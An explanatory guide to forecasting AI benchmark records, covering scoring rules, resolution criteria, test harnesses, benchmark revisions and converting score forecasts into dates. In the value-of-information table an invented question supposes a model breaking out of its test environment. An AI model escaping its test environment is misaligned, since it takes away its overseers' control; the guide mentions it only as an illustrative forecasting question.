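# Forecasting AI benchmark scores: writing the questions, running the workshops and checking the results

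## What a benchmark forecast is and how it is scored

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and outside testers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark forecast is a prediction of either the best score any system will have reached by a certain date or the date by which the best score will pass a certain mark.

From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers one such question: "What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?" (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). FrontierMath consists of several hundred original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Each problem typically takes a specialist hours or days. The best score was 2% when the survey opened. In December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which reportedly scored 24%, so late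 respondents were forecasting from a much higher starting score than early ones.

A reply of "40%" leaves out most of what a forecaster thinks. A complete forecast has at least two parts: a median, which the forecaster thinks the true answer is as likely to exceed as to fall short of, and an 80% interval, a range with an 80% chance of containing the answer. Take someone who gives a median of 40% and an interval from 25% to 65%. By convention the leftover 20% falls half on each side, so this person sees one chance in ten of a result below 25% and one in ten of a result above 65%. A second forecaster with the same median and an interval from 37% to 44% holds a very different view, and anyone deciding whether to prepare for a score of 60% would want to know which of the two to believe. AI Digest made the interval optional. Of the 353 people who answered the FrontierMath question, 132 left a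 valid one, by the count of Epoch AI, the research organisation that built the benchmark. (The middle respondent's median was 40%; the answer turned out to be 40.7%.)

Resolution means declaring the answer to a question, and the resolution criteria are the written rules that define the answer and name who decides it. A reference figure is a current score or past trend printed in the question, like the 2% and the 24% above. A score question, like AI Digest's, asks what the score will be on a fixed date, while a date question asks when a fixed score will be reached.

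Most people who want these forecasts need them to prepare for something. For example, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced AI models, requires signatories to set out tiers of risk and the safeguards needed at each tier. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier their models have reached so far. The estimate may be a time range or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and aggregate forecasts.

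Recording forecasts as numbers also makes it possible to check claims about the pace of AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own AI 2027 scenario and found that measured progress was roughly 65% as fast as they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with what forecasters, researchers and company heads had expected, and found that most had underestimated it. The two results are compatible because AI 2027 predicted much faster progress than most people did.

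### Records, ceilings and saturation

In a score question, forecasters predict the record score, which is the best score that any eligible system has reached on the benchmark by the given date. Researchers call it the "state of the art". It falls only if somebody withdraws a result or alters the test.

Fixed conditions make a record worth forecasting. Adamczewski and Bloom observe in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the public hears about AI's successes on open mathematical problems but mostly not about its failures, so the success rate is unknown. Their benchmark uses a fixed set of 68 problems that were unsolved in August 2026 and gives every AI system $300 per problem and no human help. One of the five systems they tested scored 3% (two problems), and the other four scored zero.

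A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score possible in practice, given its scoring and its faulty items, and it need not be 100%. According to analyses that Epoch AI cites, 5 to 10% of the items in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, probably have errors, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%. On RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks, a score of 1 matches a human expert's reference solution, and Epoch AI puts the theoretical maximum at 1.82.

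A benchmark is saturated when record scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a ratio, R, which is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical noise expected in that gap. The saturation index is exp(−R²), so it approaches 1 as the leading systems become indistinguishable. Of the 60 language benchmarks the paper examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

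The index needs care because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. It gives about 0.78, or "high" saturation, for the five results on FrontierMath Erdős, even though 66 of the 68 problems remain unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues use the term "stagnation" when the leading models' scores cluster well below the ceiling, and they concede that this is often hard to distinguish from saturation. Forecasters still have to try, because scores on a stagnated benchmark can jump when a new kind of system arrives, while scores on a saturated one have almost no room to rise.

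### Four settings

A survey puts the same questions to many people, usually once. Its organiser can see how opinion varies within a known population and compare subgroups. Binksmith and colleagues, for example, compared replies received before o3's announcement with those received after it. For a single headline number, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses the median of all the forecasters' medians. Surveys can also collect reasons in bulk. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a standing panel whose members spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation over the first three rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on the fourth round, in which the panel forecast the record on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult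 programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026. Recruitment is the weak point of surveys. AI Digest found its respondents mainly through X and its own newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

In a tournament, people answer many questions and are scored by a published rule, which shows the organiser who forecasts well. The best-known one began in 2011, when the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA started a four-year contest on geopolitical and economic questions. *Asking Better Questions* (Dardaman and Gupta, 2023) recounts how the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team of volunteers and won, beating even the agency's own analysts. They called the top 2% of their volunteers superforecasters, and the word now covers anyone with a top record in such contests, which have mostly dealt with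 geopolitics. Online platforms run similar contests continuously and let people revise their forecasts. On Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, 15 forecasters at one stage predicted that the FrontierMath record would reach 65.7%; a later estimate on Metaculus, from 22 forecasters, was 42.4%. Surveys can resemble tournaments, and AI Digest's survey also had a public leaderboard.

In a prediction market people trade contracts that pay out if a stated outcome occurs, so the price of a contract works as a probability. The organiser gets an estimate that moves with the news and need never ask anyone again. Companies can run one internally: Dardaman and Gupta mention a Google market with over 175,000 predictions from more than 10,000 employees. Manifold, a public site, copied AI Digest's question as *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, with AI Digest's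 figure as the deciding source. Early in 2025 and again later in the year, the market gave these probabilities:

| Record score at the end of 2025 | Early 2025 | Later in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–35% | 6% | 57% |
| 35–40% | 9% | 16% |
| 40–45% | 12% | 9% |
| 45–50% | 15% | 8% |
| 50–65% | 21% | 5% |
| 65–100% | 38% | 5% |

We can estimate a median and an interval from such a table if we assume that the probability is spread evenly within each range and that the lowest range effectively starts at 24%, the score OpenAI had already reported. The early prices then imply a median of about 56% and an 80% interval from 37% to 91%, and the later ones imply a median of about 34% and an 80% interval from 26% to 50%. Prices don't include the traders' reasons, so the table doesn't explain why they changed their minds.

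A workshop brings a small group together for a few hours. The members write down estimates, explain them to each other and revise them. Tetlock and Mellers did something close to this when they put their best forecasters into teams. Dardaman and Gupta see the benefit in open reasoning, which lets others challenge an assumption or supply a missing fact. The organiser gets the arguments and points of disagreement as well as a number, and can fix a badly worded question on the spot. The drawback is that the members' opinions are no longer independent after hours of discussion.

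### Marking a yes/no forecast

Once a question resolves, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a penalty. The oldest in common use is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for questions with two possible answers:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that the FrontierMath record will reach 50% by the end of 2025. It did not, so the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09. If it had, the penalty would have been 0.7² = 0.49. A forecaster's result is the average penalty over all questions, and lower is better.

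Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.5² = 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is the usual baseline for knowing nothing. Guessing is worse, since picking 0% or 100% by coin flip averages 0.5 and picking a probability at random averages 0.33. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure, so it is worth checking which version each source uses before comparing scores.

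The squaring matters because it makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a rule as proper if no report gives a forecaster a lower expected penalty than the forecaster's true belief, and as strictly proper if every other report gives a higher one. Take a forecaster who privately believes an event has a 70% chance, and compare the Brier score with a plausible-looking alternative, the plain distance between p and y:

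| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% (the true belief) | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance does best under the Brier score by reporting 70%, whereas a penalty equal to the plain distance between forecast and outcome rewards exaggerating to 100%. If the forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = q. This assumes that forecasters want a low average penalty. A tournament that rewards only first place weakens the incentive to report honestly, because an extreme forecast may offer the best chance of winning.

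### Marking a whole distribution

A score question has many possible answers, and two rules are commonly used to grade forecasts on it. The logarithmic score is −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability (or, on a continuous scale, the probability density) that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome y. The penalty grows without limit as p(y) approaches zero, and it is infinite if the forecaster called the outcome impossible.

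The other rule is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to a result of x or lower, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the result was x or lower and 0 otherwise. At each threshold x, the bracket is the Brier score for the question "will the result be at most x?", and the integral adds up these scores over every threshold. The CRPS is in the benchmark's own units. For a forecast that is a single number, as *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) notes, it equals the absolute error, so a guess of 40% on FrontierMath would have had a CRPS of 0.7 points.

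Both rules are strictly proper, but they can still disagree about which forecast was better, as the Manifold prices show. The result of 40.7% fell in the 40–45% range, to which the market gave 12% early in the year and 9% later. The early prices therefore have the better logarithmic score, at 2.12 against 2.41. The later prices have a clearly better CRPS, at about 4 points against 10 on the same assumptions as before. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to what happened, while the CRPS also rewards probability placed near the result, as *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016) explains. Most of the probability in the early prices lay above 50%, far from the result. An organiser should pick the rule before the exercise starts, because Waghmare and Ziegel warn that proper rules may rank imperfect forecasters differently however much data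 comes in. Of the two big public platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

Calibration is a separate check of how closely stated probabilities match how often things happen. For intervals, it is measured by coverage, the share of intervals that contain the answer. If a forecaster gives 80% intervals on 50 questions, about 40 should contain the answer; 25 would mean the intervals were too narrow, and 49 that they were too wide.

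Coverage across people is weaker evidence than coverage across questions, because everyone's interval is checked against the same result. In the AI Digest survey, 76.5% of the 132 FrontierMath intervals contained the result, which is close to 80%. But if one stronger model had been released in December 2025, many of those intervals could have missed.

Good coverage alone does not make a forecast useful, since an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the result. An organiser who has collected only intervals can use a score that penalises width. The standard interval score for an 80% interval is its width plus ten times the distance by which the result fell outside it, and lower scores are better. On FrontierMath, the interval from 25% to 65% contained the result and would have scored 40, while an interval from 42% to 50% missed by 1.3 points and would have scored 21.

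## Choosing the benchmark and writing rules that settle the question

A benchmark is worth forecasting if its record score has room to rise, its tasks will stay the same, somebody will keep running it, and the answer would change a decision. Many benchmarks meet these conditions when the organiser writes the question but stop meeting one of them before the question closes.

It is easy to misjudge how much room a benchmark will have for higher scores when the question closes. ARC-AGI-3, run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *Results* gives the best score as 7.78% on 9 July 2026, 30.16% on 24 July and 99.95% on 2 September. In early July the end-of-year score would have looked very uncertain, but by 2 September it could rise by only another 0.05 points, although part of the jump came from a change of test setup.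 Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its research-level part, also has little room left. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for its September model, gives a score of 98%.

OSWorld, a set of 361 simple computer tasks, was not stable. According to Epoch AI, its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and have since updated a tenth of the instructions. A tenth of the tasks also depend on live data from the web. People who answered AI Digest's survey in January 2025 were forecasting a score on tasks that had mostly changed by December.

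Too few people ran RE-Bench, the set of seven machine-learning tasks. The survey's 2025 answer, 1.13, was the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of them. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 could plausibly have done better, but neither had a score. The two missing tasks also make 1.13 harder to interpret, because the highest possible score ranges from 1.25 to 2.53 depending on the task. Over all seven tasks the highest possible score is 1.82, but over five it could be from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are missing.

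A published testing policy is a good sign that scores will keep coming. ARC Prize's policy covers how it tests, what it spends and how soon it publishes results. But ARC Prize also reserves the right to choose which models to test, so a forecaster can't be sure that the best system will get a score.

### Conditional trees

Whether an answer would change a decision is hard to judge by eye. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, developed a way to measure it. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Every interview started from one distant "ultimate question", which was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The steps were:

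1. The interviewee gave a probability for the ultimate question.
2. The interviewee suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an earlier date, often 2030, and that would change this probability a lot.
3. The interviewee picked the best of these events and gave a new probability for the ultimate question, assuming that the event had happened.
4. The interviewer repeated the exercise for later dates, building a chain of events that leads towards the ultimate question.

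A team of writers turned the events into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and then about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. From their answers McCaslin and colleagues calculated each question's value of information (VOI). For a question c and an ultimate question U:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c) ‖ P(U))

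P(U|c) is the probability of U if the answer to c is yes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability q is from the old one, p. For a yes/no event it equals q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). The VOI is then the expected improvement in a forecaster's logarithmic score on U from learning the answer to c. Dividing it by the entropy of U, which is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) with p = P(U), gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty about U that the answer would remove on average.

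Take a company that sees a 40% chance that it will need stronger safeguards next year. It could put any of these questions to forecasters (the numbers are invented):

| Question | Chance of yes | Chance of needing safeguards if yes | If no | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the record score pass 80% by June? | 50% | 60% | 20% | 13% |
| Will a model break out of its test environment by June? | 2% | 95% | 39% | 2% |
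| Will the record score, now 49%, pass 50% by June? | 98% | 41% | 10% | 0.7% |

A break-out would change the company's mind the most, but it is so unlikely that the question about it is worth about a sixth as much as the question about 80%. The question about 50% is worth almost nothing because everyone already knows the answer. For a score question, the same sum covers ranges of scores instead of yes and no.

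Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on Manifold and Metaculus. By the superforecasters' own estimates, the best interview question would remove 6.3% of their uncertainty and the best popular one 0.28%. These figures come from eight people, all of whom put the risk of extinction below 1%, and they may change their minds by more or less than they expect. The study found weak evidence that superforecasters learn more from questions about concrete harms, while experts put more weight on capabilities and alignment. A benchmark score may therefore not matter to whoever reads the forecast.

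McCaslin and colleagues report several problems with their procedure. Interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events, and the interviewers later wished they had asked how likely each event was. To save the experts' time, five colleagues who knew their views well stood in for them when the team shortlisted questions, but the real experts did not find the stand-ins' choices more informative than the other questions. The full procedure is also a lot of work, and for most purposes McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that yield one or two questions each. For a benchmark forecast, a quicker version is to ask the person who will use the result for the three probabilities in the table for each candidate question.

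### The clairvoyant test

Decision analysts have long checked questions for ambiguity by imagining a clairvoyant who can see every future fact, including every score, log file and press release, but who refuses to interpret anything. A question is clear if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means.

Even a clairvoyant couldn't answer "When will AI solve FrontierMath?" without knowing whether "solve" means all the problems or most of them, and whether a developer's own figure is enough. The name "FrontierMath" is also ambiguous. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. Both sets also have an older version with different problems, and FrontierMath Erdős is a separate set of 68.

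A question can pass this test and still be about the wrong thing. The clairvoyant could say whether any news site will report a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but we would learn little about the model from a yes unless the report also gave the test setup. To catch such cases, McCaslin and colleagues had their question writers imagine ways each draft could resolve "yes" although the event the expert had in mind had not happened, and ways it could resolve "no" although the event had.

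### Which systems count, and under what conditions

AI Digest's survey for 2026 has unusually detailed eligibility rules. They appear in the Manifold market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31*, which copies one of the survey's questions. Any AI system counts if it operates within "realistic deployment constraints" and has no unfair advantage over the people whose results it is compared with. For example, if those people had no internet access, the AI can't have it either.

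The clairvoyant could not resolve a question that relies on "realistic deployment constraints", because the phrase leaves unclear whether a model counts before its release. Developers sometimes publish scores for unreleased models. OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath result in December 2024 and released the model the following April. Someone who wants early warning of what AI can do should probably count such models, while someone planning for what the public can use should not.

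One benchmark can also have several records. ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, is used in a yearly contest. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner, Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private test set, and that all the winning systems are open source and run offline. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a different set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%. A question about "the best score on ARC-AGI-2" could resolve to either score.

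A system may also have seen the answers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the company had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Under AI Digest's rules, the judge adjusts or disqualifies a score if there is evidence that such exposure raised it substantially, but outsiders may never get that evidence. A stricter rule would count only the 20 problems that OpenAI had not seen, but each would then be worth five percentage points and the score would be much noisier.

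**Test setup.** A model takes a test through software, called a harness or scaffold, that gives it the task, supplies its tools and controls what it remembers between steps. ARC Prize has two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. Its standard harness treats every model alike and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Its "Provider Adapter" uses features designed by the model's developer to preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

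Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in November 2026 with the adapter. With the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). ARC Prize's results table lists only the 100.00% score for the model on ARC-AGI-3. If a question about the record doesn't specify the setup, its answer could be off by about 30 points.

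The setup can also decide which model leads. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 led ARC-AGI-3 with 30.2%, against 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then changed two settings in its own harness and got 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI points out in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that commercial developers fit the harness to each model, which a generic harness cannot do. François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, conceded that different settings may make comparisons between companies unfair, but he accepts them as long as the company reports the settings and the cost. The standard harness is better for following progress across models and years, while a fitted one comes closer to what customers get, so a question should name one of them.

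**Attempts.** Some developers let a model answer k times, grade every answer with a program and keep the best, a method known as pass@k. GPT-5 Pro solved six of FrontierMath's 48 Tier 4 problems (13%) in each of two runs, but eight (17%) were solved in at least one run. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5 solved 46% of an earlier version of Tiers 1–3 at least once in 32 runs, and that all the runs of all the models together solved 57%. AI Digest's rules exclude pass@k on FrontierMath because a mathematician normally submits one answer and has no automatic grader to pick the best of several.

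That exclusion leaves a smaller loophole. A developer can run the whole test ten times, with one answer per problem, and publish only the best run. Counting only the first complete run, or the average of all runs, closes this loophole. ARC Prize runs the test only once.

AI Digest's rules also limit spending on compute to what it would cost to pay people for the same result. Suppose a test has ten problems, and paying a mathematician to solve them would cost $100 for the cheapest, $200 for the next and so on up to $1,000. If an AI solves four of the ten, its budget is the cost of the four cheapest problems, which is $1,000, plus $400 (the price of the most expensive of those four) for each of the six it failed. The total is $3,400, and the score doesn't count if the AI cost more than that to run. The rule excludes scores that a developer achieved only by spending heavily on computing power.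 Its drawback is that somebody has to estimate the human cost of every problem.

Testers' own limits are easier to apply, but testers can change or exceed them. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI raised the amount of text a model could process per problem tenfold on 13 November 2025 because models kept reaching the old limit. That was seven weeks before AI Digest's 2025 questions closed. ARC Prize's policy caps each run at $10,000, yet the costs it lists for GPT-6 Astra's runs range from $17,332 to $49,791. A forecaster who relied on the cap might have ruled out the runs that set the record.

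### Whose measurement counts, and by when

When o3 appeared, OpenAI measured it at about 25% on FrontierMath, but Epoch AI's highest figure for the model was 18.7%. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used a better harness or more computing power, or that different problem sets may explain the gap, since OpenAI tested on 180 problems and Epoch AI on 290. AI Digest listed OpenAI's figure as the current score in its 2025 question but settled the question with Epoch AI's measurements. On Epoch AI's scale, the record rose 22 points during the year, from 18.7% to 40.7%. A forecaster who started from OpenAI's 24% needed to predict a rise of less than 17 points to reach 40.7%.

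AI Digest's Tier 4 question for 2026 resolves to the "highest reported accuracy", which allows developers' own figures. Developers tend to report figures from the setup that suits them. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gives its ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that ARC Prize published a score of 62.7% alongside that figure the same day. A rule that names one tester and one page as the source of the score avoids this problem.

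Someone has to apply the rules, however carefully they are written. AI Digest named Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project as the final judge for 2026. For the 2025 survey, he both decided the answers and chose the scoring method, so he committed to staying anonymous on the public leaderboard. It is better still if the judge makes no forecasts.

**Dates.** A new model has at least three dates: when the developer announces it, when the public gets access, and when an outside tester publishes a score. The answer to a question about "the best score by 31 December" can depend on which of these must fall before the deadline. ARC Prize may publish up to 30 days after release for models it tests beforehand, and up to 30 days after the test ends for models already on sale. A model released in mid-December may therefore have no score until January or later. Under AI Digest's rules, the judge may include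 a model that was released in 2026 but scored afterwards, provided the delay gave it no unfair advantage, such as a harness that nobody had in 2026.

The answer can also change after the judge has declared it. Epoch AI's review of the 2025 survey first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled its error from 6.3 points to 12.6. On 23 January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems, each worth about two points, and adjusted the scores of several models from the previous year. An organiser needs a second date, a few weeks after the first, on which the answer becomes final.

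### Revised benchmarks and missing scores

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a new version on 12 June, having corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the ranking of models had barely changed but that scores were higher across the board, with Claude Fable 5 at 88% on Tier 4.

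AI Digest's survey had closed on 25 January, so its forecasters had the old problems in mind. Under the survey's successor clause, the question moves to an updated version if that version has "comparable difficulty". It isn't obvious that the new version does. The stable ranking suggests that both versions measure the same skill, but a forecast made on the old scale would tend to be too low on the new one. In Tier 4 alone, 19 of the 50 original problems needed correction or removal. If models always failed the faulty problems, a system that solved all the sound ones would have scored about 62% in January and close to 100% in July.

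A numerical rule would need less judgment. For instance, the organiser could use the new version if it changes at most a tenth of the tasks, and otherwise the old version, provided somebody still runs it. Alternatively, the organiser could test a few models on both versions and convert the forecasts. Either way, forecasters should know the rule before they answer.

Some revisions change the baseline from which growth is measured. METR, which made RE-Bench, estimates AI systems' time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that they can complete at a stated success rate. On Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, which copies another of AI Digest's questions, a trader pointed out that METR's updated method had raised its figures for late 2025. Growth in 2026 is then measured from a higher base, so the doubling time looks longer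 than it would have under the old figures, even if the 2026 models are just as good.

Other benchmarks change their tasks on purpose. LiveCodeBench Pro brings in new programming problems every quarter, so that models can't have seen them in training. Soon after the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median forecast of 14% for the hard problems, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the set from the third quarter of 2025. The institute noted that the question would resolve to at least 33%, even if scores on later sets were lower. A reader commented that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four leading models at the time of the question had each solved one. The experts' median forecast therefore amounted to about two problems. When the highest score on any quarter's set counts, one easy quarter can decide the answer. A question could instead name one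 quarter's set or use the average of the last four.

Sometimes the score a question asks about is never published. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions. The paper describes a system that writes questions automatically. An expert checked 100 of the system's questions and found that three needed annulment because the data did not exist. In one case a US government shutdown had stopped an agency from collecting the data, and in the other two the source named in the question did not publish that kind of figure. The easiest precaution is to open the source before the forecasters start and check that it contains last year's answer.

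AI Digest's time horizon question has a good fallback in case METR publishes nothing further. The answer comes from a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the record time horizons over the 12 months before the latest record, so the judge could still calculate it from the older records. One commenter worked out that this would have given an answer of 3.7 months in early 2026. For a plain score question, the equivalent is to keep the last published record, but only if somebody was still testing new models. If nobody was, it is better to void the question, because the lack of testing would look like a lack of progress.

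### A worked rewrite

The first step in rewriting "When will AI solve FrontierMath?" is to choose the benchmark. AI has a reported score of 98% on Tier 4, so someone could argue that it has already solved that tier. FrontierMath Erdős still leaves plenty of room for improvement, since the best of the first five systems solved two of its 68 problems. Its conditions are also clear. Epoch AI (2026) gives each model one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time, and keeps a public list of the problems that anyone has solved, with or without AI.

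That list matters because 17 of the problems now have solutions. None of the models that Epoch AI had evaluated by late October had training data recent enough to include them, but future models will. The rewritten question therefore counts only problems that are still open:

*On what date will the public first have access to an AI system that solves at least half of the open problems in FrontierMath Erdős?*

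| Clause | Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The 68 problems that Epoch AI chose in August 2026 | Confusion with Tiers 1–3, Tier 4 or their older versions |
| Threshold | At least 50% of the problems that Epoch AI lists as unsolved on the day the run starts | Arguments about "solve", and credit for repeating a published proof |
| Systems | Any AI system open to the public, free or paid, working without human help | A record from a model that nobody outside the company can use |
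| Test setup | The setup that Epoch AI uses for all developers' models | A gap like the one between 70.3% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Attempts and compute | One attempt per problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours; the first complete run counts | Pooled attempts, hand-picked runs and a budget that grows during the question |
| Measurement | Only official benchmark runs that Epoch AI publishes | A choice between two figures, as with o3 |
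| Date | The day the public gets access, up to 31 December 2028, if Epoch AI publishes the score by 28 February 2029 | Disputes over announcement, release and test dates |
| Final answer | Corrections after 28 February 2029 have no effect | A late change like OSWorld's |
| Revision | If Epoch AI corrects or removes six problems or fewer, the corrected scores count; if more, only scores on the original set count | Arguments about "comparable difficulty" |
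| No report | If no run in 2028 meets these rules and no earlier system reached the threshold, the question is void; otherwise the answer is "after 2028" | Mistaking an absence of tests for an absence of progress |
| Judge | A named person who makes no forecast and publishes the reasons for any ruling | A judge with a stake in the answer |

The clairvoyant would still need to ask what happens if mathematicians and other AI systems solve nearly all of the 68 problems first. With only four left, a system could reach 50% by solving two. One more rule therefore excludes any run that starts with fewer than 20 problems open. The easier problems will probably be solved first, so solving half of those still open in 2028 may be harder than solving half of those open now. No rule removes this effect of the moving threshold, so forecasters should know about it before they answer.

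Twelve rules are a lot to read, especially in a survey with a dozen questions. McCaslin and colleagues had their question writers consider how much effort each draft would take to answer. Rules that could change a careful forecaster's estimate, such as the threshold, the test setup and the budget, belong directly under the question. The rest can go on a linked page, as long as it is public before the first forecast.

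## Asking for a score or asking for a date

An organiser can ask what the record score will be on a given date or when the record will reach a given score. In principle the answers contain the same information. Let M(t) be the record score by date t, and let T be the first date on which the record reaches some score s. Since the record never falls, it has reached s by date t exactly when M(t) is at least s, so

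P(T ≤ t) = P(M(t) ≥ s)

For example, the chance that the record reaches 60% by the end of 2028 equals the chance that the record at the end of 2028 is 60% or higher. Take a forecaster who has given these (invented) probabilities for a benchmark whose record is now 30%:

| Record at the end of | Below 40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 2028 | 20% | 25% | 25% | 30% |
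| 2029 | 10% | 15% | 20% | 55% |

Adding the last two columns gives the chance that the record has reached 60%, which is 20% by the end of 2027, 55% by the end of 2028 and 75% by the end of 2029. The differences between these figures are the chances that it happens in a particular year. The last column alone does the same for a threshold of 80%:

| Threshold | By the end of 2027 | During 2028 | During 2029 | Later or never |
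|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 35% | 20% | 25% |
| 80% | 5% | 25% | 25% | 45% |

If we spread each year's chance evenly over the year, the median date is early November 2028 for 60% and October 2029 for 80%. The median date for a threshold is always the date when the median score forecast reaches it, but averages do not convert in this way. The ends of an 80% interval swap places, because the early end of the date interval is the date when the upper end of the score interval reaches the threshold.

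Three score questions therefore give rough dates for any threshold, while one date question covers only a single threshold. The table also makes contradictions easy to spot. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance that the record would be 80% or higher at the end of 2028, but a 25% chance for the end of 2029, would have made a mistake, since the record can't fall.

The equation holds only if both questions use the same rules, such as whether a model counts from its release or from when its score is published. It also fails if the record score drops because a tester withdraws a score or revises the tasks.

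### How score errors turn into date errors

If the record is rising by g points a year and a forecaster's score estimate is wrong by e points, the forecaster's date will be wrong by about e/g years. An error of 3 points shifts the date by just over a month when the record gains 30 points a year, and by 18 months when it gains 2 points a year.

Date questions are most fragile near the ceiling, where records usually rise slowly. On a test of 50 problems, one faulty problem is worth two points, which can shift the date by a year if the record is rising two points a year. The ceiling may also be uncertain. If it lies somewhere between 90% and 95%, as it probably does on SWE-bench Verified, the question "When will the record reach 93%?" may have no answer.

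When the record is rising fast, a small error in timing can cause a large error in a score forecast. A forecaster who foresaw the jump in the ARC-AGI-3 record from 30% to almost 100%, but expected it six weeks too late, would have been about 70 points too low on a question about the score in early September 2026, and six weeks late on a question about when the record would pass 50%.

METR's time horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so if a measurement is wrong by a factor k, the date on which the record passes a threshold moves by log₂(k) times the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between the people who did the tasks would change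 the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would move the date by 1.2 doubling times, or more than eight months if the horizon doubles every seven months. A forecast of the growth rate can therefore be quite reliable even if the forecast date for any particular threshold is not.

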